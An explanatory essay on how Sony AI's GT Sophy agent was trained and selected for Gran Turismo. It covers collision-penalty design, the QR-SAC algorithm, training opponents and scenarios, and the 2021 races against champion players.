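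The reward for gaining on rivals, which has a weight of 3, weakens the deterrent against hitting them. Suppose the agent taps a car 5 metres ahead at a speed difference of 2 metres a second, and the car spins. As the rival falls from 5 metres ahead to 20 metres behind, where the bonus stops counting, the agent gains about 25 × 3 = 75 points, while the penalty for the tap is 8. If we ignore the risk to the agent's own car, tapping raises its expected score when it makes the rival spin more than about one time in nine.

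Tapping another car is risky for the agent, because it would lose far more than 8 points if it lost control. But the risk depends on the car, the corner and the agent's skill, and an agent that could reliably tap others without spinning would have a reason to do so. Lee and colleagues also tracked how long their agent spent in contact with other cars, so they could judge its sportsmanship separately from its results.

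*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a paper about adjusting reward functions, lists 0.5 as the default weight for the speed-based collision penalty in Gran Turismo 7 races. The paper changes the weights for collisions and overtaking to make an agent more aggressive or more timid.

### Removing the penalties

To measure what the collision penalties contributed, Wurman and colleagues trained one variant without the any-collision penalty and another with none of the three. Teams of four raced against four copies of the October 2021 GT Sophy at Sarthe. Each result is the average of ten seven-lap races and combines the team's score with its number of questionable collisions. These collisions are counted automatically, and the researchers call the count a rough indication of possible penalties.

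GT Sophy became more aggressive as the researchers removed parts of the collision penalty, and test drivers and stewards judged both resulting variants much too unsportsmanlike. The axis on the chart of these results runs to 120 questionable collisions, while the axis on the matching chart for agents trained against different opponents stops at 50. This suggests that removing penalties led to more bad contact than even a poor choice of opponents.

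Human judgments of the agents usefully supplement the automated count of questionable collisions, because the count relies on the same kind of hand-written rules that earlier agents had learned to get around. The count is more trustworthy here than it would be as a reward, since no agent was trained to keep it low. Wurman and colleagues don't report how many people judged the variants or whether the judges knew which version they were watching.

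The agent trained without the any-collision penalty drove too aggressively, even though it was still penalized for hitting cars ahead and for unsporting contact. This fits the explanation about loopholes. But removing a penalty also lowers the total penalty for collisions, and the researchers didn't describe a variant that raised the other two to compensate. The agent may have been aggressive because it found gaps in the more selective penalties, or because collisions were penalized less overall.

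The experiment also doesn't show how much the rear-end or unsporting-collision penalty contributes on its own, because no variant removed only one of them. Since the opponents were copies of GT Sophy, which brake and turn much as the agent does, the counts may be different in races against people.

### Paying for other drivers' mistakes

The any-collision penalty penalizes GT Sophy even for collisions that any steward would blame on a rival, such as when the rival brakes too late and hits GT Sophy from behind. This matters less when GT Sophy can't do anything about the contact. If every available action ends in the same collision, the penalty lowers the value of all of them equally and doesn't change the agent's choice.

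The penalty distorts GT Sophy's driving when GT Sophy could avoid contact by yielding. Suppose a rival tries to pass on the inside of a corner from too far back. GT Sophy can take its normal line and be hit, or wait and lose the position. A steward would blame the rival for the collision, but the penalty still gives GT Sophy a reason to yield.

The size of the penalty determines whether GT Sophy yields or holds its line. Suppose yielding would lose it 5 metres of progress and 10 metres relative to the rival. Under Lee and colleagues' weights, it would lose 5 + 3 × 10 = 35 points. The penalty for contact at a speed difference of 5 metres a second is 18.5 points, so the agent would hold its line. If the fixed part of the penalty were 30 instead of 6, the total would be 42.5 and the agent would give way. A human who knew this could then gain places by threatening to crash.

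Some of this caution is good driving, because a collision can ruin a race for both drivers, whoever gets the penalty. Experienced drivers therefore also avoid accidents that wouldn't be their fault. A small reward penalty for any contact encourages the agent to do the same, but too large a penalty encourages it to yield to aggressive opponents.

In exchange for these errors, the team got a penalty that is very hard to exploit. GT Sophy can't change the contact flag by swerving at the right moment or placing its car slightly ahead of a rival's, so it can avoid the penalty only by avoiding contact. The penalty also needs no labelled examples and covers the borderline incidents on which stewards disagree. I think this was a sensible trade, given that a week before the event the alternative had produced agents unfit to race.

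None of the three penalties covers unfair driving without contact. Wurman and colleagues meant the any-collision penalty to discourage pushing cars off the road, but it applies only if the cars touch. If GT Sophy moves towards the edge of the track and the rival backs off to avoid a crash, GT Sophy receives no penalty and gains ground, which earns points. This works better against more careful rivals. GT Sophy can also weave in front of a faster car without penalty, as long as the other driver avoids contact.

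In the *Peer Review File*, a referee for *Nature* remarks that the researchers spend many paragraphs on etiquette but seem to mean only that certain collisions are not allowed. This is a fair description of the reward function. The people who chose the training opponents and judged the finished agents applied a broader standard of etiquette, and they could reject an agent that squeezed its rivals off the track.

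### Collision penalties in the 2025 baseline

Sony's researchers later returned to assigning blame. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* tests whether language models can write reward functions, and uses the GT Sophy reward for comparison. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined this reward over time, and two of its components deal with collisions between cars.

GT Sophy's reward list includes two penalties for hitting other cars. One is a fixed penalty for any collision, as in 2021. The other is more complex and depends on an estimate of who was at fault. If GT Sophy is judged to be at fault, the penalty is the square of the difference between the two cars' velocities. The list has no separate penalty for unsporting collisions.

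| | GT Sophy, 2021 | Lee and colleagues' agent, 2025 | GT Sophy baseline, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost for any contact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost that grows with the square of the velocity difference | If the other car is ahead | For any contact, as the formula is written | If the program blames GT Sophy |
| Extra fixed cost for unsporting contact | Sarthe only | No | No |

The 2025 fault-based penalty could correct some of the errors in the 2021 rear-end penalty. GT Sophy would no longer lose extra points when a rival half a metre ahead swerves into it, provided that the program identifies the swerve. GT Sophy could also lose points for a hard hit on a car beside or slightly behind it, which the rear-end penalty ignored.

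The fixed penalty probably explains why the researchers could try fault-based penalties again. In 2021, an agent that fooled the hand-written rules could hit other cars without penalty. With the fixed penalty, an agent that fools the rules still receives the fixed amount for a collision, so it gains less by fooling them.

The paper doesn't give the formula for deciding fault or the weights, so outsiders can't check how often the program would agree with a steward. The researchers measure their agents' sportsmanship by total contact time, as Song and colleagues did, rather than relying on the program's fault decisions. They note that human experts usually judge the agents intended for the game.

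## Training: the learning algorithm, the opponents and the practice scenarios

The same reward function can produce a considerate driver or a reckless one, because it scores only what happens. An agent that never meets an early-braking opponent during training never receives the penalty for hitting one, however large it is. GT Sophy's etiquette therefore depended on which opponents it trained against and in what situations, and on an algorithm that could link a penalty to the steering that had led to it a second earlier.

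### The policy and its critics

Wurman and colleagues call their algorithm quantile regression soft actor-critic, or QR-SAC. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that trains several neural networks together. The actor is the policy. A critic network takes an observation and an action and predicts the total discounted reward if the car takes that action and then follows the policy.

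In each round of training, the program corrects the critics' predictions using the rewards the car received, and shifts the policy towards the steering and throttle that the critics rate most highly. The critics are used only in training, so they can have information that the policy lacks during a race. In Lee and colleagues' camera-based agent, the critic received precise information about the cars' positions, while the policy had only the camera view and the car's own sensors.

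During practice, the policy produces a range of steering and throttle values and picks from it at random. SAC adds a small bonus for keeping this range wide, so that the agent keeps trying alternatives instead of settling too early on one way of driving.

A policy trained to maximise a critic's predictions will also learn to choose actions that the critic overrates. QR-SAC therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions. The critics learn partly from their own earlier predictions. To keep those predictions steady, QR-SAC also keeps a slow-moving copy of each critic, which shifts 0.5 per cent of the way towards the original after every update.

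### Thirty-two predictions instead of one

An ordinary critic predicts only the average future reward. Suppose a passing attempt gains 40 points nine times out of ten and loses 200 the tenth time. The average is 16 points, which is not close to either result.

For each action, QR-SAC's critics predict 32 numbers, called quantiles, that range from the worst likely outcome to the best. In this example, about three of them should settle near −200 and the rest near 40. Training sets the quantiles by correcting each one unevenly. For the 29th, the correction is about eight times as strong when the prediction is too low as when it is too high, so the prediction rises until about 89 per cent of outcomes lie below it.

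The policy still maximises the average of the 32 numbers, so GT Sophy is no more cautious about a pass that might end badly than about a safe move with the same average. Any caution has to come from the size of the penalties.

### Learning from seven steps at a time

To correct a critic, the program needs a target for each of its 32 numbers. In the code that Wurman and colleagues published, the target for the i-th number is

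yᵢ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁶r₇ + γ⁷(Zᵢ − α log π)

The r terms are the rewards the car received over the next seven steps, or 0.7 seconds. Zᵢ is the i-th number the slow copy of a critic predicts for the situation at the end of those steps, if the car then takes an action the current policy would choose. The term −α log π is the bonus for randomness, which is larger when the policy was less likely to choose that action. α is 0.01, and the discount γ⁷ is about 0.93.

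The target therefore combines seven rewards the car received with an estimate of all later rewards. The usual method uses only one received reward. Suppose GT Sophy turns in too sharply and touches a rival on the fourth step, which brings a 100-point penalty. The seven-step target for the first step already includes that penalty, discounted to 97 points. With one-step targets, the penalty would spread back through the critic's predictions one step at a time.

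A drawback of longer targets is that an older version of the policy may have chosen the later actions, so a promising first move can get a low score because the old policy steered badly afterwards. Wurman and colleagues did not correct for this. They also left the randomness bonus out of the intermediate steps, which strict SAC would include. In the *Peer Review File*, they tell the referees that this was simpler and saved computation, and that seven-step targets improved performance substantially anyway.

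Both additions helped in solo laps at Maggiore. Agents trained with plain SAC averaged more than half a second slower than those trained with the July 2021 version of QR-SAC, which used five-step targets, and they were too slow to beat the best human. The number of steps mattered even more:

| Steps in the target | Average lap at Maggiore |
|---|---|
| 1 | 115.95 s |
| 3 | 114.86 s |
| 5 | 114.47 s |
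| 7 or 9 | Just under 114.4 s |

The team moved to seven steps for the October races. Most of the gain comes from the first few steps. The difference between five and seven is less than a tenth of a second over five runs and may be partly due to chance.

The reason the quantiles help is less clear. Wurman and colleagues wanted the agent to be better able to predict how varied a race can be, but the test used solo laps, with no other cars to cause variation. One referee asked twice for an explanation, and the team replied that it had a hypothesis but would leave the investigation to future work. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* still used QR-SAC in 2025 to train agents for Gran Turismo 7.

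### Why large penalties upset the critics

The squared speeds in the off-course and rear-end penalties made the critics hard to train. Whatever the weight, the penalty for going off course at 250 km/h is 25 times the penalty at 50 km/h. Steps with such large penalties are rare, and the critic's prediction can be far off when one occurs.

The program corrects a network using its gradient, a list of the direction and size of the change to make to each of the network's internal numbers. Very large errors can produce very large changes that spoil the predictions for ordinary driving. Wurman and colleagues limited the overall length of the critics' gradient to 10. If the gradient is longer, the program shrinks every change in proportion, without altering the direction of the correction.

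The limit applies to a single gradient calculated from a batch of 1,024 steps, so one violent crash can shrink the corrections from the other 1,023 steps as well.

### PlayStations and driving hours

Gran Turismo Sport runs only on PlayStations and only in real time, so the team couldn't speed up the simulation. Instead, the agent drove up to 20 cars at once on each console. A separate computer with one graphics processor, or half of a newer one, trained the networks while the consoles kept collecting driving data.

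The consoles sent their driving data to a replay buffer that held up to 10 million recorded steps, or about 278 hours of driving by one car. Training started once the buffer held 40,000 steps, all from cars steering at random. The program then drew batches of 1,024 steps from the buffer and sent the latest policy back to the consoles after every 6,000 batches. The 20 consoles could replace the buffer's contents in about 42 minutes if each recorded 20 cars, but it took longer in practice because some of the cars were opponents.

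| | Solo laps | Racing against other cars |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 4 consoles | 10 | 21 |
| Training time | About 8 days | 7 to 12 days |
| Hidden layers in the network, with 2,048 units each | 2 (July 2021) | 4 (October 2021) |

In both cases, one console mainly tested the current policy. In solo driving at Maggiore, the agent lapped faster than 95 per cent of human players within a day or two, then trained for at least nine more days to gain tenths of a second. All 15 runs that the team compared became faster than the best human there. Most took about 10 days to do so, and the slowest took 25. The team estimated that one console would have needed about 240 days to train the agents that raced in October.

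The team began with 10 consoles and ended with access to more than 1,000, enough to run nearly 50 racing experiments at once. Each experiment still took a week or more, so when Polyphony Digital's drivers rejected the agents shortly before the July races, the team had time for roughly one full training run with the new penalties.

### Why practising against copies taught bad habits

Programs for Go and other games have become very strong through self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. Wurman and colleagues found simple self-play inadequate for racing because human drivers sometimes brake early for a corner, which copies of GT Sophy don't do.

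Suppose GT Sophy follows 4 metres behind a rival at 70 metres a second, and both cars can slow by at most 20 metres a second every second. If the rival is a copy of GT Sophy, it brakes at the same point on the track as the follower, so it starts only about 0.06 seconds earlier and the cars don't touch. If the rival instead brakes a quarter of a second before the follower, it is already 5 metres a second slower when the follower starts to brake. The follower has no grip left to brake harder, so it hits the rival about 0.7 seconds later.

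GT Sophy could react much faster than that, but only if practice had taught it to watch for early braking. When it races copies of itself, it can follow at 4 metres and still earn full reward, because the rear-end penalty almost never applies. Raising the penalty would hardly help, since the agent would still rarely incur it.

Sony's team therefore used a mix of opponents, some of them agents from earlier experiments and others the game's slower built-in AI. For each practice race, the program picked opponents at random from a pool, with some more likely to appear than others, and varied the built-in AI's settings. According to the paper's first draft, quoted by a referee in the *Peer Review File*, the team chose earlier agents that did not drive in an unsportsmanlike way. The researchers replied that they judged this by rough measures and the impressions of Polyphony Digital's drivers.

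Unlike human drivers, who have to check mirrors or look sideways, every opponent in the training mixture had full knowledge of the cars around it. Wurman and colleagues note that GT Sophy therefore never learned to exploit blind spots. By the same reasoning, it never practiced against a driver who turns into a corner without noticing a car alongside.

### What the choice of opponents changed

To test the mixture of opponents, the team trained two other agents against different opponents and entered them in the same kind of races as the agents trained without collision penalties. The agent trained only against the built-in AI became too aggressive, while the one trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive.

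The paper doesn't explain either result, but the reward function may help explain both. The built-in cars are slow, so an agent that practises only against them can pass quickly and has little need to learn to drive beside an equally fast car. Aggressive opponents cause contact that GT Sophy can avoid only by yielding, so the any-collision penalty could teach an agent trained against them to give way.

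This makes a fixed reward function hard to judge on its own. A penalty that works well against polite opponents may be too large against rough ones, because they trigger it more often. A team that changes the training opponents may have to tune the penalties again.

The test opponents were copies of GT Sophy, which had trained partly against its own predecessors. The agent trained on the full mixture was therefore probably better prepared for these races than the other two agents.

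### Situations that rarely arise

Some skills need an opponent's help to practise. In a slingshot pass, GT Sophy follows a car closely down a long straight, gains speed in its slipstream and then pulls out. The chance to do this may come a few times in a race or not at all. If the car in front always keeps to the right, GT Sophy learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left. Wurman and colleagues call this the exposure problem.

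The researchers used mixed-scenario training. A retired competitive Gran Turismo driver helped them pick a few situations on each track that were likely to decide a race, and the training program started cars in varied versions of those situations.

At Sarthe, GT Sophy practised eight kinds of scenario:

- Five covered the whole track, with zero, one, two, three or seven opponents starting nearby. Each lasted 150 seconds, and the program varied the place, starting speeds, gaps and opponents.
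- One was a standing start with eight cars on the grid.
- One was a slipstream pass against a single car. A simple controller kept that car on a set path, such as the left side of the road, so that GT Sophy had to learn to pass on either side.
- One was the final chicane in light traffic.

GT Sophy practised all the scenarios throughout training, whereas Song and colleagues' overtaking agent had learned in stages. Practising them together meant that GT Sophy didn't have to give up an old skill while it learned a new one, but the engineers had to set by hand how often each scenario appeared.

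The Sarthe training also included mistake learning. When GT Sophy lost control of its car during a test, the program saved the situation from shortly before and started new practice runs from it. The program limited how many consoles could be used for these runs, since an agent that often lost control could otherwise have taken up all of them.

The team also used scenarios to fix faults seen at the July 2021 event. GT Sophy had been timid near other cars, and at one point at Sarthe it slowed down and moved over to let human driver Tomoaki Yamanaka pass. It had also lost places at the starts. In the peer review, the researchers say they adjusted the practice scenarios to address these problems, which they could do without changing any penalty.

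### Keeping a skill once learned

Even with every scenario in the buffer, GT Sophy often lost skills between one stage of training and the next. The program drew batches at random, so each scenario's share varied from batch to batch. If slipstream passes made up 1 per cent of the buffer, a batch of 1,024 steps would contain about 10 from those passes, but 7 or 13 would be common. The contents of the buffer also changed as new driving data replaced old.

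The team divided the replay buffer into 8 to 10 tables, mostly one per scenario, and drew a fixed share of every batch from each. The effect of this sampling method is visible in the team races that the researchers also used to test the passing bonus, where 19.5 points is a tie.

| Training | Average team score |
|---|---|
| Full training | 19.73 |
| No scripted cars in the slipstream practice | 19.41 |
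| No slipstream practice | 18.57 |
| No slipstream practice, and one table for everything | 16.73 |

Removing the slipstream practice lowered the score by 1.16 points, and merging the tables into one lowered it by a further 1.84. The 0.32-point difference for the scripted cars could be due to chance. The team didn't test a single table with the slipstream practice included, so the results show the benefit of separate tables only for an agent trained without that practice.

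A second test measured how often GT Sophy completed a set slipstream pass at different points in training. The agents with full training retained the skill more reliably, but even their success rate rose and fell from one saved version to the next. The last version was not always the best, so the team had to choose among thousands.

Both tests show that scenario training made GT Sophy more competitive, but they give little evidence about whether it made GT Sophy fairer, because neither counted collisions. The researchers also didn't remove the grid starts, the chicane practice or mistake learning, where an effect on contact would be easiest to find.

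### Storing the moments that lead up to an event

A scenario's table holds all the driving that follows a particular kind of start, and most of it may be uneventful. In *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay*, Kompella, Walsh and colleagues (2022) instead group driving by the events that occur in it. A designer specifies an event, such as entering a strong slipstream, and how many of the preceding steps to keep. Whenever the event occurs, the program copies those steps into a separate table, and every training batch takes a fixed share of its data from that table.

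The program stores the ten seconds before a pass along with the pass itself because the critic has to learn the value of both. If it stored only the pass, it would have to find those ten seconds by chance among millions of ordinary steps.

The researchers, several of whom had worked on GT Sophy, tested this on a fairly straight 1,700-metre section of Sarthe. The agent started 10 to 40 metres behind one car driven by the built-in AI. To win, it had to gain speed in that car's slipstream, pass it and stay ahead to the end of the section. One table held the 10 seconds leading up to a strong slipstream, and another held the 15 seconds leading up to a first-place finish. Each table supplied 10 per cent of the training data.

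The team ran each method five times. Every run with event tables learned about as quickly as the best run without them, while the runs without them varied widely. Late in training, one run without event tables had the largest winning margins, but the runs with them had larger margins on average. The main gain in this test was therefore reliability, which is valuable when each experiment can have only a few runs, because an unlucky run can make a good reward function look bad.

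In a second experiment, Kompella and colleagues used event tables for leaving the track in solo laps, and they report that this reduced off-course driving. A fast agent rarely leaves the track, so its buffer fills with clean laps and the critics can forget how bad a mistake is. In a simpler test, a maze with penalty squares, agents without event tables learned the route but later forgot how to handle a slightly different starting square.

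The same forgetting could affect racing etiquette. As GT Sophy gets better at avoiding other cars, the buffer contains fewer collisions, so the critics have fewer examples of how much a collision lowers the return. An event table for contacts would be an obvious remedy, but neither Gran Turismo experiment used contact as an event.

Event tables work well only if the designer picks useful events. In the maze tests, tables built around poorly chosen events did no better than ordinary random sampling, and could do worse when they took up too much of each batch.

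### Finding out which reward caused a behaviour

When an agent drives timidly, its engineers need to know whether a collision penalty is too large, the passing bonus too small, or something else is wrong. A critic that predicts one total for all eight reward components can't help much with this. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a critic with a separate prediction for each component. Since the reward is a weighted sum, the predictions add up in the same way:

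Q = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + w₈Q₈

If the method were applied to GT Sophy's eight reward components, Q₁ to Q₈ would be the predicted future rewards from each, and Q would be the total that the policy maximises.

The researchers calculate a component's influence from how steeply its weighted prediction changes when the action changes slightly, because the size of a prediction doesn't show how much it affects the driving. On an empty straight, GT Sophy might expect hundreds of points from progress wherever it steers within its lane, so progress would have little influence on the steering. A small expected collision penalty could have much more influence if it changes sharply as the car moves towards a rival.

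The researchers tested the method on eight standard problems, mostly simulated robots, but not in Gran Turismo. The closest parallel to GT Sophy's timidity is a two-legged robot that had to cross obstacles but tended to stand still early in training. The influence measure showed that the penalty for falling dominated the robot's choices, while the predicted reward for moving forward was close to zero. The researchers reduced the weight of the falling penalty to 0.01, then raised it gradually to almost 1 over a million updates. Over ten runs, the robots moved forward significantly more in early training.

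A collision penalty could discourage an agent early in training from trying to overtake in the same way. Increasing the penalty gradually is close to what Song and colleagues did with their overtaking agent. However, GT Sophy's early timid agents had a different problem, because they were still timid after training was complete.

The simplest version of the separate predictions made learning worse. Two corrections brought it back to the level of plain SAC or slightly above, but the better one slowed training on the robot from 174 updates a second to 26. A slowdown that large would be impractical for an agent that already needs 12 days, although MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that a faster implementation may be possible. The version without the slower correction ran at 142 updates a second and did about as well as SAC on most of the problems.

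The method can identify a likely cause, but it can't predict the result of changing a weight, because each component's prediction holds only if the agent keeps driving as it does now. If engineers halve the any-collision penalty, GT Sophy will learn to drive differently and have different collisions, and they will have to retrain it to find out what those collisions are.

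## How the racing version was chosen, and the 2021 races against champions

GT Sophy's skills rose and fell from one saved policy to the next, so the team couldn't simply race the latest one. Wurman and colleagues narrowed thousands of candidates to a few in stages, and in the later stages people judged how the candidates treated other cars.

### From thousands of candidates to a few

The first stage was automatic. Each policy drove one race against other AI agents, and the program recorded its lap times, its collisions and how much it left the course. The program then kept the policies on the Pareto frontier. A policy is on the frontier if no other policy does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one.

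Suppose, with invented numbers, that one policy laps Sarthe in 194.0 seconds with two collisions. The filter removes a policy that laps in 194.5 seconds with two collisions, because the first is faster with the same number of collisions. It keeps a policy that laps in 195 seconds with no collisions and one that laps in 193.5 seconds with five. The team can therefore apply the filter without deciding how many tenths of a second a collision is worth, but this only postpones the decision, because some very rough policies remain.

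A single race is also a poor test of racing etiquette. If a thousand policies each averaged two collisions a race, occurring at random, about 135 would finish a given race without a collision. The filter would favour those 135, although they drive no more cleanly than the rest.

The team then put the remaining policies through an "n-athlon", a fixed set of tests of lap speed and of important situations such as starting and using the slipstream. The program scored every policy on every test and ranked the results in a spreadsheet. A human committee studied the spreadsheet, plots and videos and picked a few policies that seemed the most competitive and best behaved.

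Next, every pair of these policies competed in a series of races that used the same team scoring as the real event and counted collisions. The committee chose the ones that seemed most likely to beat the human drivers while keeping penalties low. Finally, test drivers at Polyphony Digital ran short races against the remaining candidates, and the team considered their impressions in its decision.

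Because the committee watched videos, it could reject a policy for squeezing a rival without touching it, which the reward function did not penalize. Earlier agents had learned to exploit the hand-written rules about blame, but GT Sophy couldn't learn to exploit the committee's judgment, because the committee saw each policy only after training and its verdicts never affected the reward.

Choosing after training limits the committee to behaviour that training has already produced, so the team had to retrain when the test drivers rejected its agents before the July races.

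Wurman and colleagues don't explain how the committee weighed speed against contact, or how often its members disagreed. Another group might have chosen a gentler or rougher version from the same thousands of candidates. Some of GT Sophy's etiquette in the races therefore came from the preferences of a few people at Sony AI and Polyphony Digital.

### A separate policy for the start at Sarthe

The start at Sarthe was the hardest part of the selection. The final chicane is so close to the starting line that the race had to begin from a standstill, so all eight cars accelerated together and reached the first chicane in a bunch. Eight copies of GT Sophy might get through it fairly smoothly, but with human drivers in the field, there was always some bumping.

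The team tried many variations of the reward function, looking for a policy whose starts the test drivers would accept and that wouldn't give up too many places. For the October 2021 race, it used two policies. One that started well drove the first 2,100 metres, less than a sixth of a lap, and a slightly more competitive one drove the rest.

Using two policies was a practical way around a limit of the fixed reward function. The same penalties apply in a crowded chicane and on an open straight, but a driver needs more restraint in the chicane. The team could use the cautious policy where eight cars were close together without slowing GT Sophy for the rest of the race.

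### The time trials

Before the team races, three top players each tried to beat GT Sophy's lap time with no other cars on the track. Gran Turismo's *Race Together* dates these attempts to 28 and 30 June 2021, while Wurman and colleagues treat them as part of the event on 2 July. As they drove, the players could see a "ghost", a replay of GT Sophy's car.

| Track | Car | Player | Player's best lap | GT Sophy's lap | Difference |
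|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Mercedes AMG GT S | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s | 1.547 s |
| Lago Maggiore | Porsche 911 RSR | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s | 0.217 s |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Red Bull X2019 | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s | 1.808 s |

GT Sophy gained most of its time at Sarthe in the hardest chicanes and corners. Fraga, who had won the 2018 Nations Cup in Gran Turismo and a championship in real cars, often braked later than GT Sophy and briefly caught up. He then had to brake for longer and left each corner more slowly, so he lost more than he had gained.

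Wurman and colleagues also compared 100 of GT Sophy's laps on each track with the best laps of thousands of players. At Seaside (more than 12,000 players) and Sarthe (almost 9,000), all 100 laps were faster than the best human lap. At Maggiore, GT Sophy's average lap was about as fast as the best lap among more than 17,700 players.

Gallo was the only player on any of the tracks whose time fell within the range of GT Sophy's lap times. After the time trial he improved his best from 114.466 to 114.181 seconds, which was faster than the GT Sophy lap that had beaten him. He was the only player in the Maggiore data who had seen GT Sophy's line round that track. He may have learned from it, although a champion might have gained the 0.3 seconds through continued practice anyway.

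### The defeat in July

The team races took place at Polyphony Digital's headquarters in Tokyo. Pandemic travel restrictions limited the human team to players in Japan, but it was still strong. In 2020, Takuma Miyazono had become the first player to win all three titles at the world finals. Tomoaki Yamanaka had won the 2019 Manufacturer Series, Ryota Kokubun had come third in the 2020 Nations Cup, and Shotaro Ryu, the youngest, had been runner-up in a national youth championship. They raced four copies of GT Sophy over four laps at Seaside, six at Maggiore and seven at Sarthe, where points counted double.

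On 2 July, a GT Sophy car won each of the first two races. The other three GT Sophy cars did less well, and judging by the finishing places, the team led by only 40 points to 38 before the last race. The human drivers then came first, second, fifth and seventh at Sarthe, where points counted double. They won that race 48–30 and the event 86–70. Without the double points, they would have won the event 62–55.

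Sony AI traced the defeat at Sarthe to several faults. GT Sophy had qualified with a lap nearly 1.5 seconds faster than any human's, yet its leading car stayed about a second behind the second-placed human until the last lap. On that lap, the car named Sophy Orange used Yamanaka's slipstream to pass him. He then used its slipstream to pass it back on the final straight, and the logs show that GT Sophy braked as he did so.

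Another car, Sophy Jaune, had spun off the track on lap 6. In July, each car had two policies, one for driving alone and one for traffic, and switched between them depending on whether other cars were near. Sophy Jaune switched mid-corner. The traffic policy took that corner on a more conservative line and couldn't control the car at the higher speed the solo policy had reached.

Sophy Jaune's race also contained a clue to why the other cars drove slowly. Alone after its spin, it drove the fastest lap of the night, 3:13.225. The engineers then placed a test opponent about 60 metres ahead of the agent, and the agent slowed down as it had in the race.

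### What changed in 111 days

The team had 111 days before the rematch. It replaced the two policies with one, using a deeper network. The larger network trained more slowly but eventually matched the solo policy's speed while also learning to race other cars. This stopped the car from switching abruptly between policies in mid-corner. In the October rematch, Sophy still switched policies once, at Sarthe, but at a place the engineers had chosen in advance.

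Besides changing the practice scenarios and inputs, the team built stronger training opponents. The earlier ones had been too slow to fight back once GT Sophy passed them, so it had rarely had to defend its position against a car attacking from behind.

The team also added the July failures to the selection tests. One new test, run on every track, checked whether a policy lost speed when an opponent was far ahead. Another recreated Yamanaka's pass and checked whether the policy braked. A fast, clean policy that gave way under pressure could now fail before reaching the committee.

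### The October rematch

GT Sophy won the rematch on 21 October 2021 by 104 points to 52, against the same drivers with the same cars and tracks. Its cars took first and second place in every race, along with fourth and fifth at Seaside and Maggiore and fifth and sixth at Sarthe.

| | July: GT Sophy | July: humans | October: GT Sophy | October: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 40 with Maggiore | 38 with Maggiore | 27 | 12 |
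| Maggiore | (see above) | (see above) | 27 | 12 |
| Sarthe (double points) | 30 | 48 | 50 | 28 |
| Total | 70 | 86 | 104 | 52 |

Some of the margin came from the starting grid. The team with the best qualifying time, which in October was GT Sophy, started from the odd-numbered places and the other team from the even ones. If all three races had finished in starting order, GT Sophy would have won by 88 points to 68. It earned that advantage by being faster when driving alone, and only its other 16 points came from gaining places in traffic.

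The race at Sarthe began badly for GT Sophy despite the special starting policy. The car in pole position, Sophy Orange, collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last place. The humans took an early lead. By lap 4, Sophy Orange was back in second, and it passed Yamanaka for the lead almost exactly where he had passed it in July. This time it didn't yield when the two cars were nearly side by side, and it won the race.

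The team then ran a friendly race against the same drivers, using the starting policy throughout. The results were similar, which suggests that this more cautious policy was not much slower. However, this was only one race, and the drivers had nothing to win.

Luck is unlikely to explain the October result as a whole. If all eight cars had been equally likely to finish in any position, a given team would have had about a 1% chance of taking the first two places in all three races.

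### Speed made up for poor strategy

Wurman and colleagues still judged GT Sophy weak at strategy after this win, because it passed too early on straights and attacked rivals who were about to slow down for a penalty. The time trials help to explain why these mistakes did it so little harm. At the July pace, GT Sophy would gain about 12.7 seconds on Fraga over seven laps of Sarthe, several times the time lost to a three-second penalty. A driver that much faster can attempt a bad pass, lose the place and try again.

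Maggiore is a better test of racing skill because GT Sophy's advantage over Gallo there would be only 1.3 seconds over six laps. GT Sophy still won the October race there 27–12, but Gallo was not on the human team and may have been faster at Maggiore than the four drivers who were.

GT Sophy also showed some skill in traffic at Maggiore in July, when two of its cars passed two humans in a single corner. The humans had moved to protect the inside, and the GT Sophy cars passed them on two different lines, neither of which was the one GT Sophy took when it drove the corner alone. Wurman and colleagues also saw it block, make emergency manoeuvres and move to keep a following car out of its slipstream. In 100 races at Sarthe between two versions of GT Sophy, most passes came on the straights, but others came on many different parts of the track.

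### Penalties and the claim of good sportsmanship

In Sony AI's *Peeking Under the Hood of GT Sophy*, the team calls GT Sophy "the first real AI that we could call a good sport". Scimex's *A robot can race faster than the world's best in Gran Turismo* includes a press release from Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, which reports that the agent drove with exceptional speed and tactics "whilst maintaining racing etiquette".

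In the October races, Sarthe had more incidents than the other two tracks. The stewards gave GT Sophy two penalties there for excessive contact, and gave the human drivers one penalty and two warnings.

These counts are too small to show whether GT Sophy's sportsmanship was better or worse than the humans'. Three penalties can't be split between two teams more evenly than two and one, and if warnings count, the humans had three sanctions and GT Sophy had two. If one team averaged two contact penalties a race and the other averaged one, it would take at least a dozen races to tell them apart with any confidence, and the two events together had six.

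Wurman and colleagues don't describe the contacts that led to the two penalties, so it is hard to tell what kind of fault they reveal. A bump in the crowded first chicane would be a failure the team had expected and tried to reduce. Hitting a rival from behind on an open part of the track would be more worrying, because GT Sophy's training at Sarthe included two extra reward penalties for that.

There is also no count of lesser offences. Stewards penalise the worst incidents, and a driver can be unpleasant to race against without getting a penalty. The four drivers who raced GT Sophy were best placed to say whether it left them enough room.

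### What the drivers said

The drivers' comments that Wurman and colleagues published were made after the July events, so they describe the version that lost. Most are about speed. Fraga said that GT Sophy carried more speed into corners than he thought possible and still came out as fast or faster. Jones had been braking later than GT Sophy for the first corner, and only noticed from its ghost that braking earlier gave a better exit. Gallo couldn't get close to the ghost but found it useful because it pushed him towards his own limits.

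The two quoted drivers who had raced wheel to wheel with GT Sophy were also positive. Miyazono hoped to race it again and had felt "a kind of friendly rivalry". Yamanaka said he could improve by learning from it. Neither mentioned contact or blocking, which is mildly encouraging, but the researchers chose which remarks to print, and the drivers were guests of the company that made the agent.

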